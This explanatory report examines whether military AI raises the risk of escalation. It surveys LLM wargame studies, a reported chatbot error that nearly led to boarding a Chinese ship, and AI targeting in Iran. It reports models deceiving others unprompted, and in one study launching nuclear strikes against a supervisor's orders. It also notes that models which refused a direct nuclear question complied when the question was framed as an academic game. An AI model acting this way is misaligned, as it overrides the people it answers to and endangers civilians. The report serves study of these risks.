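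The team tested five models: GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama 2 and a version of GPT-4 without the later training on human preferences. Some simulations began with an invasion or a cyberattack, and others began in peace. Most of the models escalated within the two weeks, even from a peaceful start. They tended to build up their forces in response to one another, and all of them sometimes escalated suddenly, in ways that were hard to predict. Nuclear attacks were rare. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), who summarize the results in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, point out that peaceful actions were more common than escalatory ones.

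Computers escalated conflicts in wargames before language models existed. Rivera and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Emery, which found that heavily automated wargames were more likely to end in nuclear use. Emery suspected that the programs gave too little weight to the non-material harms of war.

To judge whether a model is unusually aggressive, researchers need to compare it with people. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared how national security experts and teams simulated by language models responded to the same US–China crisis. The game had no nuclear options, according to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds et al., 2026). Later papers describe the result slightly differently. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reports that the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent,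 2026) quotes Lamparth as saying that the models' responses "can be more aggressive" and were significantly affected by changes to the scenario.

Xu and colleagues tested 12 newer models in 2025, including OpenAI's o1, which reasons at length before it answers. Fujimoto and Benz report that these models also took catastrophic actions and deceived others without being told to, and that better reasoning did not solve the problem. In some cases a model launched a nuclear strike against its supervisor's orders.

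### Payne's nuclear crisis game

Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, published the most detailed of these experiments in February 2026. He had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play 21 games totaling 329 turns. Each pair of models met six times, and each model also played once against itself.

The two countries loosely resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. State Alpha had 1,944 nuclear warheads but only 16 army divisions, while State Beta had 347 warheads and 140 divisions. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced what it intended to do (its signal) and then chose what to actually do (its action). A model could therefore announce a military exercise and launch an air strike. Both sides moved at the same time, so each chose before seeing the other's choice.

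Models chose from 30 written descriptions of actions, ranging from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Payne gave each action a value between −95 and 1,000 but hid these values from the models. The game also simulated accidents: when a model chose a nuclear-level action, which could be as mild as announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons, the game had a 5% to 15% chance of replacing it with an action one to three steps higher. Only the side whose action was replaced learned that it was an accident.

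The table gives the share of games in which each model reached each of four levels. Each model played 14 times, counting both sides of its game against itself.

| Level reached | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling (125 or more) | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Tactical nuclear use (450 or more) | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threat against cities (850 or more) | 64% | 29% | 36% |
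| All-out nuclear war (1,000) | 0% | 7% | 14% |

In 21 games, no model chose any of the eight actions, out of 30, that involved giving ground, not even a symbolic gesture. A model under pressure might fight less hard, but the mildest action any model took was to return its forces to their positions before the crisis. This happened 45 times, or in about 7% of choices.

Nuclear threats seldom made the other side back down. The opponent de-escalated about a quarter of the time after a nuclear-level action, and in 4 of 28 cases after an action at the level of tactical nuclear use or above.

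Accidents occurred in 18 of the 21 games. The instructions invited the affected model to consider telling its opponent that the escalation was unintended, but no model ever did. The opponents treated the accidents as deliberate, much as the British did when German bombers hit London by mistake in 1940.

GPT-5.2's two all-out nuclear wars both came from accidents, in which the game raised the model's chosen action to all-out war (1,000). GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning (950) in one game and a campaign of several tactical nuclear strikes (725) in the other. According to some of the paper's footnotes, GPT-5.2 chose all-out war, but the main text makes clear that it did not. Only Gemini chose all-out war, on the fourth turn of a game.

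The strikes at 725 show how deliberate and accidental escalation can combine. GPT-5.2 had acted with restraint for most of that game, and on turn 18 it announced a nuclear threat but carried out only a conventional attack. On turn 19 it announced the nuclear campaign and deliberately chose it, describing the strikes as "strictly limited to military targets", but the accident turned them into an attack on cities. Gemini, its opponent, had taken the warnings for a bluff and expected a conventional offensive.

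### What the deadlines did

Nine of the games were open-ended and could last up to 40 turns. The other 12 had a deadline of between 12 and 20 turns, when the side holding more territory would win. GPT-5.2 escalated much further in games with a deadline. The median of the highest level it reached in each game was 175 in open-ended games, which means moving tactical nuclear weapons forward. With a deadline, the median was 900, which falls between threatening cities and a final warning. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against the other models but won six out of eight with a deadline.

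The deadlines may not have caused this, because the games with and without deadlines used different scenarios. The open-ended games were about alliances and the rise of a rival power, while two of the four deadline scenarios were about national survival. Gemini chose all-out war in the survival scenario whose briefing said that an enemy nuclear attack was coming and that success "requires decisive nuclear action". Another deadline scenario said that "all options must be considered". A model might escalate after reading such a briefing with or without a deadline.

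Payne acknowledges the problem but still thinks the deadline was responsible, because the models behaved consistently across scenarios. The paper also mentions earlier rounds without an enforced deadline, in which GPT-5.2 held back even when told that survival depended on striking first. Those rounds support Payne's interpretation, but the paper gives no figures for them. Claude and Gemini hardly changed. Claude's average action level was 187 in open-ended games and 198 with deadlines, while Gemini's was 183 and 180. So even if deadlines matter, this experiment found a large effect in only one of three models.

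A deadline in this game ended play after a known turn but left the models as much time to reason as before, so it was also unlike the few minutes that a leader might have to check a missile warning. In one game, GPT-5.2 used a nuclear weapon on the last turn after reasoning that there was "no future turn to recover". The enemy had no future turn in which to retaliate either, whereas in a real crisis it could still respond after an ultimatum expired. A training simulation that ends before the enemy responds has the same flaw.

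### What the "95%" figure means

News coverage of the game gave the 95% figure two meanings. The headline of King's College London's announcement, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), applied it to signalling. Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) reported that nuclear weapons were used in 95% of games.

In Payne's paper, at least one side engaged in nuclear signalling in all 21 games, and both sides did so in 95% of them. At least one side reached the level of tactical nuclear use in 20 of the 21 games, also 95%. The exception was the game GPT-5.2 played against itself, in which neither side went beyond signalling in 40 turns.

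Although individual models reached this level in 64% to 86% of their games, 95% of all games reached it, because a game counts if either side gets there. The average for the three models is about 76%, so if the two sides acted independently, at least one would get there in 1 − 0.24², or 94%, of games.

The figure of 95% for games in which models used nuclear weapons may still be slightly too high, because it counts every action valued at 450 or more, and two of these, at 850 and 950, are threats. Payne counts three occasions on which a model made such a threat before anyone had used a nuclear weapon. Even if all three came in separate games without any nuclear use, models would have used nuclear weapons in 17 of the 21 games, or 81%.

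### Other tests of similar models

Jensen and colleagues, from the think tank CSIS and the company Scale AI, found much less nuclear use when they asked models about one decision at a time. Their benchmark includes 76 crisis scenarios written by experts in international relations. In each, the model advises a named nuclear-armed country whether to avoid escalation, threaten or use conventional force, or threaten or use nuclear weapons. The team asked eight models every question five times.

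Every model recommended using nuclear weapons in fewer than 2% of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Nuclear threats were far more common, at 8% to 22% depending on the model. Picking at random would select each option 20% of the time, so the models clearly avoided nuclear use, but some threatened it at about the rate expected by chance.

A model that rarely uses nuclear weapons on any one turn can still have a large chance of using them at some point in a game. Suppose a model uses them in 2% of its decisions, independently each time. Over 20 turns, the chance that it uses them at least once is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or 33%. If two such models play each other, the chance that at least one does is 55%. Nuclear use was also fairly rare per decision in Payne's game, where only 28 of about 650 choices reached the level of tactical use with another turn still to come.

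The models in the benchmark often changed their advice when asked the same question again. All five answers agreed for only 43% of the escalation questions, and for 24%, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An officer who asked twice could therefore get different advice on whether to make a nuclear threat.

The advice also depended on which country the model was advising. On average, the eight models recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons in 31% of answers for North Korea and 10% for the United States. Jensen and colleagues caution that this difference may not be bias, since countries have different nuclear policies. They found a smaller effect when they added sentences that said the country's survival was at stake and raised the possibility of a nuclear strike. This increased the share of nuclear recommendations by about 8 percentage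 points for the Chinese model DeepSeek and 4 for GPT-5.2, but made no significant difference for five of the eight models.

At the other extreme, Touchent designed a game in which a nuclear attack was always the winning move. The model advises Alpha in the last of ten rounds. Alpha has nuclear weapons and Beta has none, so an attack brings certain victory without retaliation. The instructions say the leadership expects a win, and they do not mention civilians. Touchent varied how badly Alpha needed the attack and ran each version 30 times per model. These are some of the results in English.

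| Model | Attacks when losing | Attacks when level | Attacks when already winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97% | 93% | 40% |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 100% | 100% | 53% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Several models, Claude Sonnet in particular, refused to answer when Touchent asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike. All nine models took part when Touchent presented the question as a move in an academic game. A refusal in ordinary conversation is therefore weak evidence of what the same model will do in a wargame.

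GPT-5.2's results varied widely across the three experiments. It recommended nuclear use in fewer than 2% of the benchmark's crises. In Payne's game, it reached the level of tactical nuclear use in 17% of its open-ended games and in all of its games with a deadline. In Touchent's game, it attacked every time it played in English. The experiments used different measures, but no single figure could describe how aggressive GPT-5.2 was in all three.

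These three experiments had no human players, but *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) gave six models and groups of business students at American universities the same briefings and lists of actions. Three of the four simulations involved international tensions, over Taiwan, the Middle East and the Arctic, and these had two rounds. Both the students and the models chose more severe actions in the second round. Severity rose most for Gemini and Claude, and the students' increase was somewhere in the middle. The models matched the students' choices in 25% to 54% of cases in the first round and 16% to 33% in the second.

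Some of the escalation in these games may therefore come from how the crisis unfolds rather than from anything specific to AI. Human players also repeatedly lost control of escalation in the Pentagon's wargames of the late 1990s. But students in a classroom are a poor substitute for national leaders, and no comparable group has played Payne's game.

### Is the cause in the model's training?

The three models in Payne's game played very differently, even though the countries and rules were the same. Claude steadily raised the pressure but stopped short of all-out war, Gemini was erratic, and GPT-5.2 held back until it faced a deadline. Payne concludes that the models have different dispositions and suggests that human feedback may have shaped them. If the people who judge a model's answers in training dislike aggressive ones, the model may learn to avoid escalation even in a game that rewards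 it.

This hypothesis mainly explains GPT-5.2's restraint. Payne thinks that training gave the model a high threshold for escalation, which the prospect of certain defeat could overcome. Even then, the model tried to keep its nuclear strikes away from cities. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*, summarise the idea as saying that human feedback produces "escalation-happy patterns", which is close to the opposite of what Payne argues about GPT-5.2. But Payne also wonders whether training taught the models how to escalate but not how to give in.

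Payne could not test this without access to OpenAI's training. The 2024 experiment had a more promising comparison, because it included GPT-4 both with and without training on human preferences. But the version without that training could take in less text, so Rivera and colleagues did not give it the record of past actions. Any difference between the two versions could have come from the missing history.

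Ankit Panda, who studies nuclear policy at the Carnegie Endowment, and Andrew Reddie, who runs wargames at the University of California, Berkeley, think the cause is more likely to be the text models learn from. They point out that the classic books on nuclear strategy, including Schelling's and Kahn's, are mostly about threats and resolve. Much less has been written about how to end a war after limited nuclear use, or how to accept defeat. Governments also exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on being believed. Officials express more doubt in private, but those conversations rarely become training data.

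This would help explain why no model in Payne's game made a concession. According to The Decoder, Jacquelyn Schneider of Stanford, who worked on both 2024 experiments, and her team had suggested a similar cause. Schneider compared the models to Curtis LeMay, an American general known for his aggressive views on nuclear weapons, but added, "We don't really know why that is."

Some indirect evidence suggests that associations in the training text matter. When Touchent told Claude Sonnet to reason in Japanese, without changing the rest of its English instructions, the model attacked in 37% of the games it was already winning, compared with 93% when told to reason in English. Its Japanese reasoning also used more moral language. This may be because Japanese writing about nuclear weapons dwells more on their victims, but nobody outside the AI companies can inspect the training text to check. But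 five of the nine models attacked in most games regardless of the language.

But models have evidently also learned a lot about cooperation. In the experiment with students, Solopova and colleagues found that all six models justified their choices mainly in terms of stability, coordination and reducing risk. The training text may supply both kinds of reasoning, with something else determining which kind a model uses.

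### Is the cause in the game?

In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) suspect that language models escalate because of the goal the game gives them. The two researchers, who work at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, ran a wargame between two nuclear-armed countries, Red and Blue, with a long-standing border dispute. The AI players set their own goals and described their moves in their own words instead of choosing from a list.

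In the first version, the two sides carried out nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. The researchers then gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, expecting this to make the conflict worse, but the players again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. In the third version, the researchers told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons.

The change is striking, but League and Dawson ran each version only a few times. Their game also differed from Payne's in its goals and its free-form moves, and they say they don't know which difference mattered. The new goal is the likelier cause, because it is the only change they report between their second and third versions.

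Payne's rules lend this explanation some support. Each turn, the side that took the more escalatory action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a big enough lead won the game. If the enemy launched a major conventional attack (80), a side that went back to its starting positions (0) would face a gap of 80, and one that proposed a ceasefire (−15) would face a gap of 95. A concession therefore lost more territory than a return to starting positions and earned nothing to offset the loss.

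The rules also rewarded the first use of a nuclear weapon. Until one side had used one, a threat to destroy cities gained no more territory than a lesser nuclear threat. After that, it counted in full. An all-out attack could win the game, because the rules declared mutual destruction only if both sides launched one in the same turn. The models could not see the values, but after each turn they saw how much territory had changed hands. In the game that ended with an accidental all-out war, GPT-5.2 called territory "the only victory metric".

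The game's measure of success ignored civilian deaths, so a model that used nuclear weapons to gain territory may have been playing well. A training score that omits the harm of a wider war has a similar problem, although the models did not learn their behaviour by playing this game.

The goal can't fully explain the escalation, though. In Touchent's game every model had the same goal and list of moves, but when Alpha was already winning, Claude Opus never attacked and GPT-5.2 always did. The 2024 simulations gave nations ambitions but no instruction to win a dispute, and most of the models still escalated from a peaceful start. It seems more plausible that the goal gives a model a reason to escalate and its training affects how far it will go.

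The list of moves seems to matter less, at least in single decisions. When Jensen and colleagues repeated some of their questions with "None of the above" added as an option, the models chose it in 12 of 64 answers about escalation. Across all the subjects in the benchmark, the models proposed 40 alternatives. Most were close to an option already on the list, often with a condition attached, and only one had a nuclear element.

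Even if the goal turns out to be the main cause, that should not reassure armed forces much, because Rivera and colleagues expect military users to give their models goals and historical background, much as the experimenters did. A headquarters that asks for a plan to hold a strait on its own terms is giving its model an instruction very like Red's.

### How to separate the explanations

League and Dawson propose an experiment with one scenario and one fixed version of a model. Half the games would give the players a goal, and half would let them choose their own. Within each half, some players would pick their moves from a list and others would describe them freely. Comparing nuclear use across the four versions would suggest what causes it.

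| Nuclear use is common | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| In all four versions | The model's training, or something else the versions share |
| Only when the game sets the goal | The goal |
| Only when players choose from a list | The list |
| Only when the game sets the goal and supplies a list | The two together |

The researchers estimate that this would take a few hundred games. Suppose the true rate of nuclear use is 20% in one version and 50% in another. With three games of each, the more dangerous version would show no more nuclear use than the other about a third of the time. With 75 games of each, the expected numbers of games with nuclear use are about 15 and 38, and random variation would rarely eliminate that gap.

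If nuclear use were common in all four versions, researchers would still have to find out which part of the training caused it. They could compare copies of one model from before and after its training on human feedback, giving both the full history of the game. If the earlier copy escalated just as much, human feedback could not be the cause. To test whether the training text was responsible, they could train a copy further on accounts of negotiated endings and see whether it began to make concessions.

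The effect of deadlines needs a separate test. Researchers could run Payne's alliance scenario and the scenario about an imminent nuclear attack, each with and without a 15-turn limit. If GPT-5.2 escalated only when there was a limit, in both scenarios, the deadline would be the cause. Human players should take part too, because otherwise nobody can tell whether people would be more restrained than the model under the same rules.

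Payne expected new versions to replace the three models soon, and as of December 2026, nobody seems to have published a rerun of the game with their successors. The newest results come from an informal test in November by the writer Samuel Fitoussi. *I gave five AIs the nuclear button* (Fitoussi, 2026) asked models whether to destroy a missile battery that was about to kill 1,000 of their own civilians, if the strike would also kill 1,000 civilians on the other side. Claude Sonnet 5.5 struck in none of 32 runs when those civilians were American, in 21 when they came from a fictional country, and in 27 when they were Chinese.

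The larger Claude Opus 5.5 did not show this pattern. One person's test of a single dilemma is weak evidence, but it suggests that games between invented countries may not predict how a model would treat real ones.

### What a wargame between models can show

Panda and Reddie object to treating these games as evidence of how people would fight a nuclear war. They argue that wargames were designed to study human judgement, and that the discussion afterwards, in which players explain their decisions, is often as valuable as the result. A game between language models shows only how language models behave. League and Dawson agree, but think this is worth knowing if leaders are going to make decisions with AI's help.

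Running many games would not remove every doubt, because all runs of one model share its biases. A model may also be repeating history when it seems to be deciding. In Napoleonic wargames that League and Dawson ran, France invaded Russia in 1812 whatever had happened earlier in the game. The countries in Payne's games resembled the Cold War superpowers, but Payne argues that the models would have avoided nuclear war if they had been copying that history. They could still have been copying the period's books on strategy, as Panda and Reddie suspect.

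Using a language model as the referee adds another source of error. In the 2024 simulations, GPT-3.5 described the effects of each day's actions, and the players based their next moves on its descriptions. If it had described one player's naval patrol as a provocation, another might have responded to a threat that the first never made. *AI Is Not Ready for Strategic Conflicts* (Matlin, 2026) lists escalation through the referee's judgements among the dangers of such games. Matlin argues that the games are useful for exposing a model's faults, but that good behaviour in them does not show that a model is safe.

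More realistic scenarios might make the results more useful to planners. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, argues that abstract games offer limited insight into real escalation. Its approach is to supply a language model with military doctrine, historical cases and findings from human wargames, then ask it about specific situations, such as a US–China conflict over Taiwan in 2030. The aim is to explore possibilities, not to predict what would happen.

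In most of these games, a model's move takes effect immediately, with no person to question it. Armed forces are more likely to use a model as an adviser, as Touchent's game and the nuclear benchmark did. But both experiments ended with the model's recommendation, and Jensen and colleagues leave it to future research to test whether such advice would change people's decisions.

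## Has AI brought a real confrontation closer to war?

Wargames between language models can't show whether people would act on a model's advice. In spring 2026, during the US-Iran war, US forces acted on a chatbot's false answer about a Chinese ship's cargo and prepared to board the ship. Officials called off the operation shortly before it was due to start. This is the clearest public case of AI bringing two nuclear-armed states closer to a clash, although the details come from anonymous sources. The evidence that AI has had this effect in other recent fighting is weaker.

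### The Chinese ship

Lillis and Cohen (2026) broke the story for CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, citing four people familiar with the episode. An analyst in US Special Operations Command had asked an AI chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest, the list of its cargo. The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence, such as intercepted communications, and wrongly answered that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst didn't notice the error. Schuler (2026) recounts in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* that the analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report, which circulated within the military.

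Commanders planned to intercept the ship. Two of CNN's sources said armed personnel were preparing to board it, and one of them and a third source said military aircraft were already in the air. According to the CNN passage reprinted in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), officials examined the report more closely "only just before the planned operation". They learned that the analyst had produced it with AI and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* adds that they stopped the operation before anything happened on the water, and the ship sailed on.

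Accounts differ on who caught the mistake. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* credits a special operations analyst. CNN's own wording credits officials and mentions the analyst only as the person who put the report together. The news agency AFP, in The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), also credits officials, so the Jerusalem Post probably misread CNN's sentence. The error seems to have gone unnoticed until aircraft were flying. If an analyst had caught it, that would suggest that checks worked at the level where the report began.

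CNN could not establish what the ship was really carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. That distinction may matter less than it seems. *Pentagon Pete's AI Strategy Almost Started War With China* (Ornedo, 2026) quotes a former senior official as saying that "the internal tools are mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick".

The US government has not publicly confirmed the story. The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to CNN, and a defence official told Ornedo that the department does not comment on specific intelligence reports. Three senior Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, then called for inspectors general to investigate, according to IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026). They also asked whether the military had withheld information about other serious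 AI targeting failures. Their letter cites "a public report" of a "potential AI-hallucination" (a hallucination is a false statement that a language model generates), so it doesn't independently confirm what CNN's sources said. As of early December 2026, no inspector general seems to have published findings.

One source told CNN that the false report "almost started a war". That may be too strong, because China would still have had to decide how to respond to a boarding. In 1993 American officials wrongly believed that another Chinese ship, the *Yinhe*, was carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. The dispute lasted for weeks, until inspectors searched the ship in Saudi Arabia and found none. China was furious, but the dispute did not lead to fighting. So intelligence agencies could make this kind of mistake long before chatbots existed.

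The 2026 plan was more dangerous than the *Yinhe* inspection, which China had agreed to. Armed Americans would have boarded the ship during a regional war, and a death on either side could have made it much harder for both governments to back down. Both governments did have reasons to contain an incident. A photograph in Ornedo's article shows Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth shaking hands with Xi Jinping in Beijing that May. After CNN published the story, *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026) reported calls from Chinese analysts for the two countries to work together on AI safety. This mild reaction came months later, so it is weak evidence of what Beijing would have done on the day.

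### Trust, speed and the analyst's question

Misplaced trust explains the case best, although the analyst and the commanders trusted different things. The analyst showed automation bias by accepting the chatbot's answer. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that the commanders knew AI had been involved. They trusted what looked like a colleague's finished work, and Schuler notes that the familiar format apparently made it look like conventional intelligence. Horowitz and Kahn found in their aircraft experiment that many people are wary of advice from AI, but their participants knew when the advice came from a machine, and a commander who didn't know could not be wary for that reason.

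The analyst's second use of AI improved the presentation but added no evidence. No common rule required anyone to look for the original source. According to CNN's sources, different parts of the military are adopting AI separately, with different tools and safety procedures and no single standard for verifying what AI produces.

Speed may also have contributed. The report arrived during a war, and forces were moving before anyone had examined it properly. But a cargo ship at 15 knots covers only about 670 kilometres in a day, which leaves far more time for checking than a missile does. No account says how long after the report's release the aircraft took off, and CNN did not say where the ship was bound. If the ship was about to enter port, commanders may have had only hours. One of CNN's sources said that "AI allows you to get to a bad idea faster", and in this case AI may have sped up the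 writing of the false report more than it shortened the time available to question it.

There is no evidence so far of confirmation bias. An analyst working during a war with Iran might have been expecting nuclear components, but nobody has published what the analyst typed. Asking "Could this cargo be for a nuclear weapon?" invites a search for supporting evidence in a way that the neutral "What is this ship carrying?" does not. The conversation record would probably show whether bias played a part, if investigators can get it.

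Nothing reported points to a learned objective that favoured force, either. The chatbot answered a question about cargo, and people decided to board the ship. Their decision does not fit the usual categories of escalation well. It would not have been accidental, since the commanders intended the boarding. They must also have expected China to object, and presumably thought that stopping a nuclear shipment was worth the risk, but their reason for acting was wrong.

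Human review stopped the operation, which is good evidence for keeping people in a position to refuse. But Biddle (2026) points out in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* that people supervised the whole episode. They had let the false report through several stages before somebody looked at it closely. Relying on a late check repeatedly is also risky. If the check catches nine false reports out of ten, the chance that at least one of five gets past it is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. According to The Maritime Executive, CNN's sources said that comparable errors had happened before.

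### Choosing targets in Iran

Lyngaas reports in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* that the US military used AI more in the Iran war than in any earlier conflict. Anthropic's Claude, running inside Palantir's Maven Smart System, searched satellite data and intercepted signals to flag possible targets for commanders. The military relied on Claude enough to keep using it in the opening attack, hours after President Trump declared that the government would stop using Anthropic's tools, according to The Wall Street Journal's *U.S. Strikes in Middle East Use Anthropic, Hours After Trump Ban* (2026).

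Reports differ on how many targets AI suggested. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports roughly 1,000 suggestions on the first day. Military Times, citing The Washington Post, reports that the software produced hundreds of sets of coordinates in the first 24 hours, when US forces hit more than 1,000 targets. If the lower figure is right, some of those targets must have come from other sources. Neither figure shows how many suggestions commanders rejected.

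The change in capacity may matter more than the first day's total. GZERO Media (2026) interviewed the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson, who said that Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before it included language models and 5,000 afterwards. Manson thinks the ability to cross-check targets is eroding, although the military maintains that commanders always make the final decision. If a headquarters had 1,000 staff hours a day for checking targets, it could spend an hour on each of 1,000 targets but only 12 minutes on each of 5,000. Software could do some of the checking, but it could repeat a mistake if it used the same data as the software that proposed the target.

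Finding targets faster can escalate a war by intensifying it, and might also make striking first more attractive. Both effects are plausible in Iran, but there is little evidence for either. No public account shows that AI influenced Trump's decision to attack or establishes how many targets the United States would have hit without AI.

### The school in Minab

In late February 2026, during the opening strikes, a missile hit a primary school in Minab, in southeastern Iran. The Decoder reports an estimate of 120 children killed, and Particle.news' *Pentagon Probes AI Role After U.S. Strike On Iranian School* puts total deaths at about 175 to 180. American investigators thought US forces were likely responsible.

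The most detailed account of what went wrong comes from the Los Angeles Times, as summarised by The Decoder. US intelligence had classified the building as an Iranian naval facility. In 2019 an analyst noticed changes at the site and recorded them in a digital tool, but the tool was not connected to the official database the military uses to develop targets. Staff later reviewed the building several times without correcting its entry. The database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual data entry. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule. In 2020 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, had warned about long-standing problems.

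AI's role is less clear. The sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blame people. Former military leaders told Semafor that the site would have been a "deliberate target", chosen in advance from intelligence and satellite images, and that the military mostly uses AI to identify unknown or moving targets. But the three senators cited public reports that an AI targeting platform had relied on outdated geographical data. Both accounts could be partly right. Officers might have put the site on a target list years earlier, and software might then have used the old entry to produce coordinates on the day of the strike.

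Either way, the database error seems to have been essential to the mistake, while AI does not. Planners using the same entry could have attacked the school without AI, and a program given a correct entry would have had no reason to treat the building as a naval facility. AI could still have made things worse by adding so many targets that staff had less time for each one, but investigators have not shown this. US procedures include an optional check on the intelligence behind a target, and it is unclear whether anyone carried it out for Minab.

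Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command, acknowledged that his forces had used "a variety of advanced AI tools" but said that people had approved the strike. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said that by 2017 he could barely find people to do targeting work, after the military had spent two decades focused on counterterrorism. That shortage existed years before Claude was used in targeting.

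The accounts of the inquiry don't link the strike to any later Iranian decision to widen the war. Such a link would be plausible, since a government whose schoolchildren have died may take a clerical error for a deliberate atrocity. But so far Minab is only weak evidence that AI causes escalation, though it is strong evidence that using old data in a fast campaign can lead to civilian deaths.

### India, Pakistan and Ukraine

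In May 2025 India and Pakistan, both nuclear-armed, fought for four days. Gunmen had killed 26 people, mostly tourists, in Indian-controlled Kashmir on 22 April. India blamed Pakistan and struck sites in Pakistan and Pakistani-controlled Kashmir on 7 May. Both countries then sent large numbers of drones at each other for the first time and attacked each other's military bases before agreeing to a ceasefire on 10 May.

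The main steps in this escalation came hours or days apart, and the two governments announced and defended them. India waited 15 days before its first strikes. This pattern looks like deliberate escalation. If automated systems had driven the escalation, some attacks should have followed one another within seconds or minutes, with leaders finding out afterwards. No public evidence shows that a machine started an exchange or that an AI system misled either side about the other's intentions.

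Drones may have affected the fighting because they carry no crew. With no pilot at risk, a government can order an attack more easily, but the side that loses a drone also has less to avenge. Automation may also have helped to limit the damage. India's government gave much of the credit for its defence to Akashteer, a system that automatically combines radar data and helps assign incoming threats to air-defence units. The government is not a neutral judge of its own equipment, but fewer successful attacks would mean less pressure to retaliate.

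The war in Ukraine was already under way when automation was introduced. Military Times interviewed Ukrainian operators who build semi-autonomous targeting systems and use them at the front. These systems can intensify the fighting by making attacks more effective. The greater danger is a wider war between Russia and NATO, and two incidents in Poland suggest how one could begin.

On 15 November 2022 a missile killed two people in the Polish village of Przewodów. Early reports blamed Russia, but the next day the leaders of Poland and NATO said it was probably a stray Ukrainian air-defence missile. In September 2025 about 20 Russian drones entered Polish airspace. NATO aircraft shot some of them down, and Poland asked its allies for formal consultations instead of striking back.

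Neither incident set off a chain of automatic responses. The governments involved had time to find out what had happened, and no machine was programmed to retaliate. That counts against the idea that any stray weapon near a tense border will lead to a larger war. The incidents don't show what would happen if two autonomous swarms faced each other, because nobody had deployed any there. AI probably had little to do with either incident, so they are better evidence of how governments behave than of how AI does.

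### Cases that stay secret

The public learned about the Chinese ship only because four people talked to reporters months later. Other near misses may still be secret. The American review of the Soviet war scare stayed secret for 25 years. China and Russia disclose even less about their military AI than the United States does, so outsiders would be unlikely to hear about it if a Chinese officer had nearly ordered an attack because of a chatbot's mistake.

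AI is not known to have caused a war, but this is not very reassuring because there have been few serious crises since armed forces began using it. If AI had a 20% chance of turning each crisis into a war, there would still be about an 11% chance of ten crises passing without AI causing a war.

Cases where AI helped prevent a war are even harder to count. An analyst might use AI to search satellite images, find that an enemy's bombers are still in their usual places, and persuade a commander not to put forces on alert. There would then be no incident for a journalist to report or a senator to investigate. Even the commander might never know whether the alert would have led to war.

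## Can military AI make escalation less likely?

AI might make escalation less likely by giving leaders more time to decide, showing them that no attack is coming, making retaliation certain enough to deter an attack, or putting machines at risk instead of people. Few cases are visible, so the argument rests mostly on theory, games and surveys. For nuclear weapons, it is also a minority view. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, Lin (2025) did a quick chatbot search for works published since 2022 and found that most took a negative view, largely because of the risk of escalation, though the majority could be wrong.

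### More minutes to decide

A missile's flight time sets a deadline, so every minute that software saves in detecting a launch gives the leader another minute to decide. Horowitz argues that faster detection could restore some of the time lost to faster missiles and let leaders reason carefully instead of acting on a first impression. In the earlier example of a 10-minute flight, the leader had two minutes to decide. If software cut detection from four minutes to one, the leader would have five.

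The second check in that example took eight minutes, so five would still not be enough. But if software also cut the check to four minutes and kept it independent of the warning, the leader could finish it in time and avoid most of the needless wars.

In a conventional crisis, either side can set the pace. A staff that once needed 60 minutes to plan a strike might need only 20 with AI. Its commander could use the 40 minutes saved to think or to strike sooner, but waiting is hard when the enemy may have the same software. Horowitz notes that armed forces want AI partly so they can act before an opponent has finished deciding.

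AI that gives leaders more time may also give them more to read. Slovic and Lin (2026) warn in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that AI could flood leaders with information in a crisis. People also may not use the time that software saves for checking, as in the case of the Chinese ship.

### Seeing that no attack is coming

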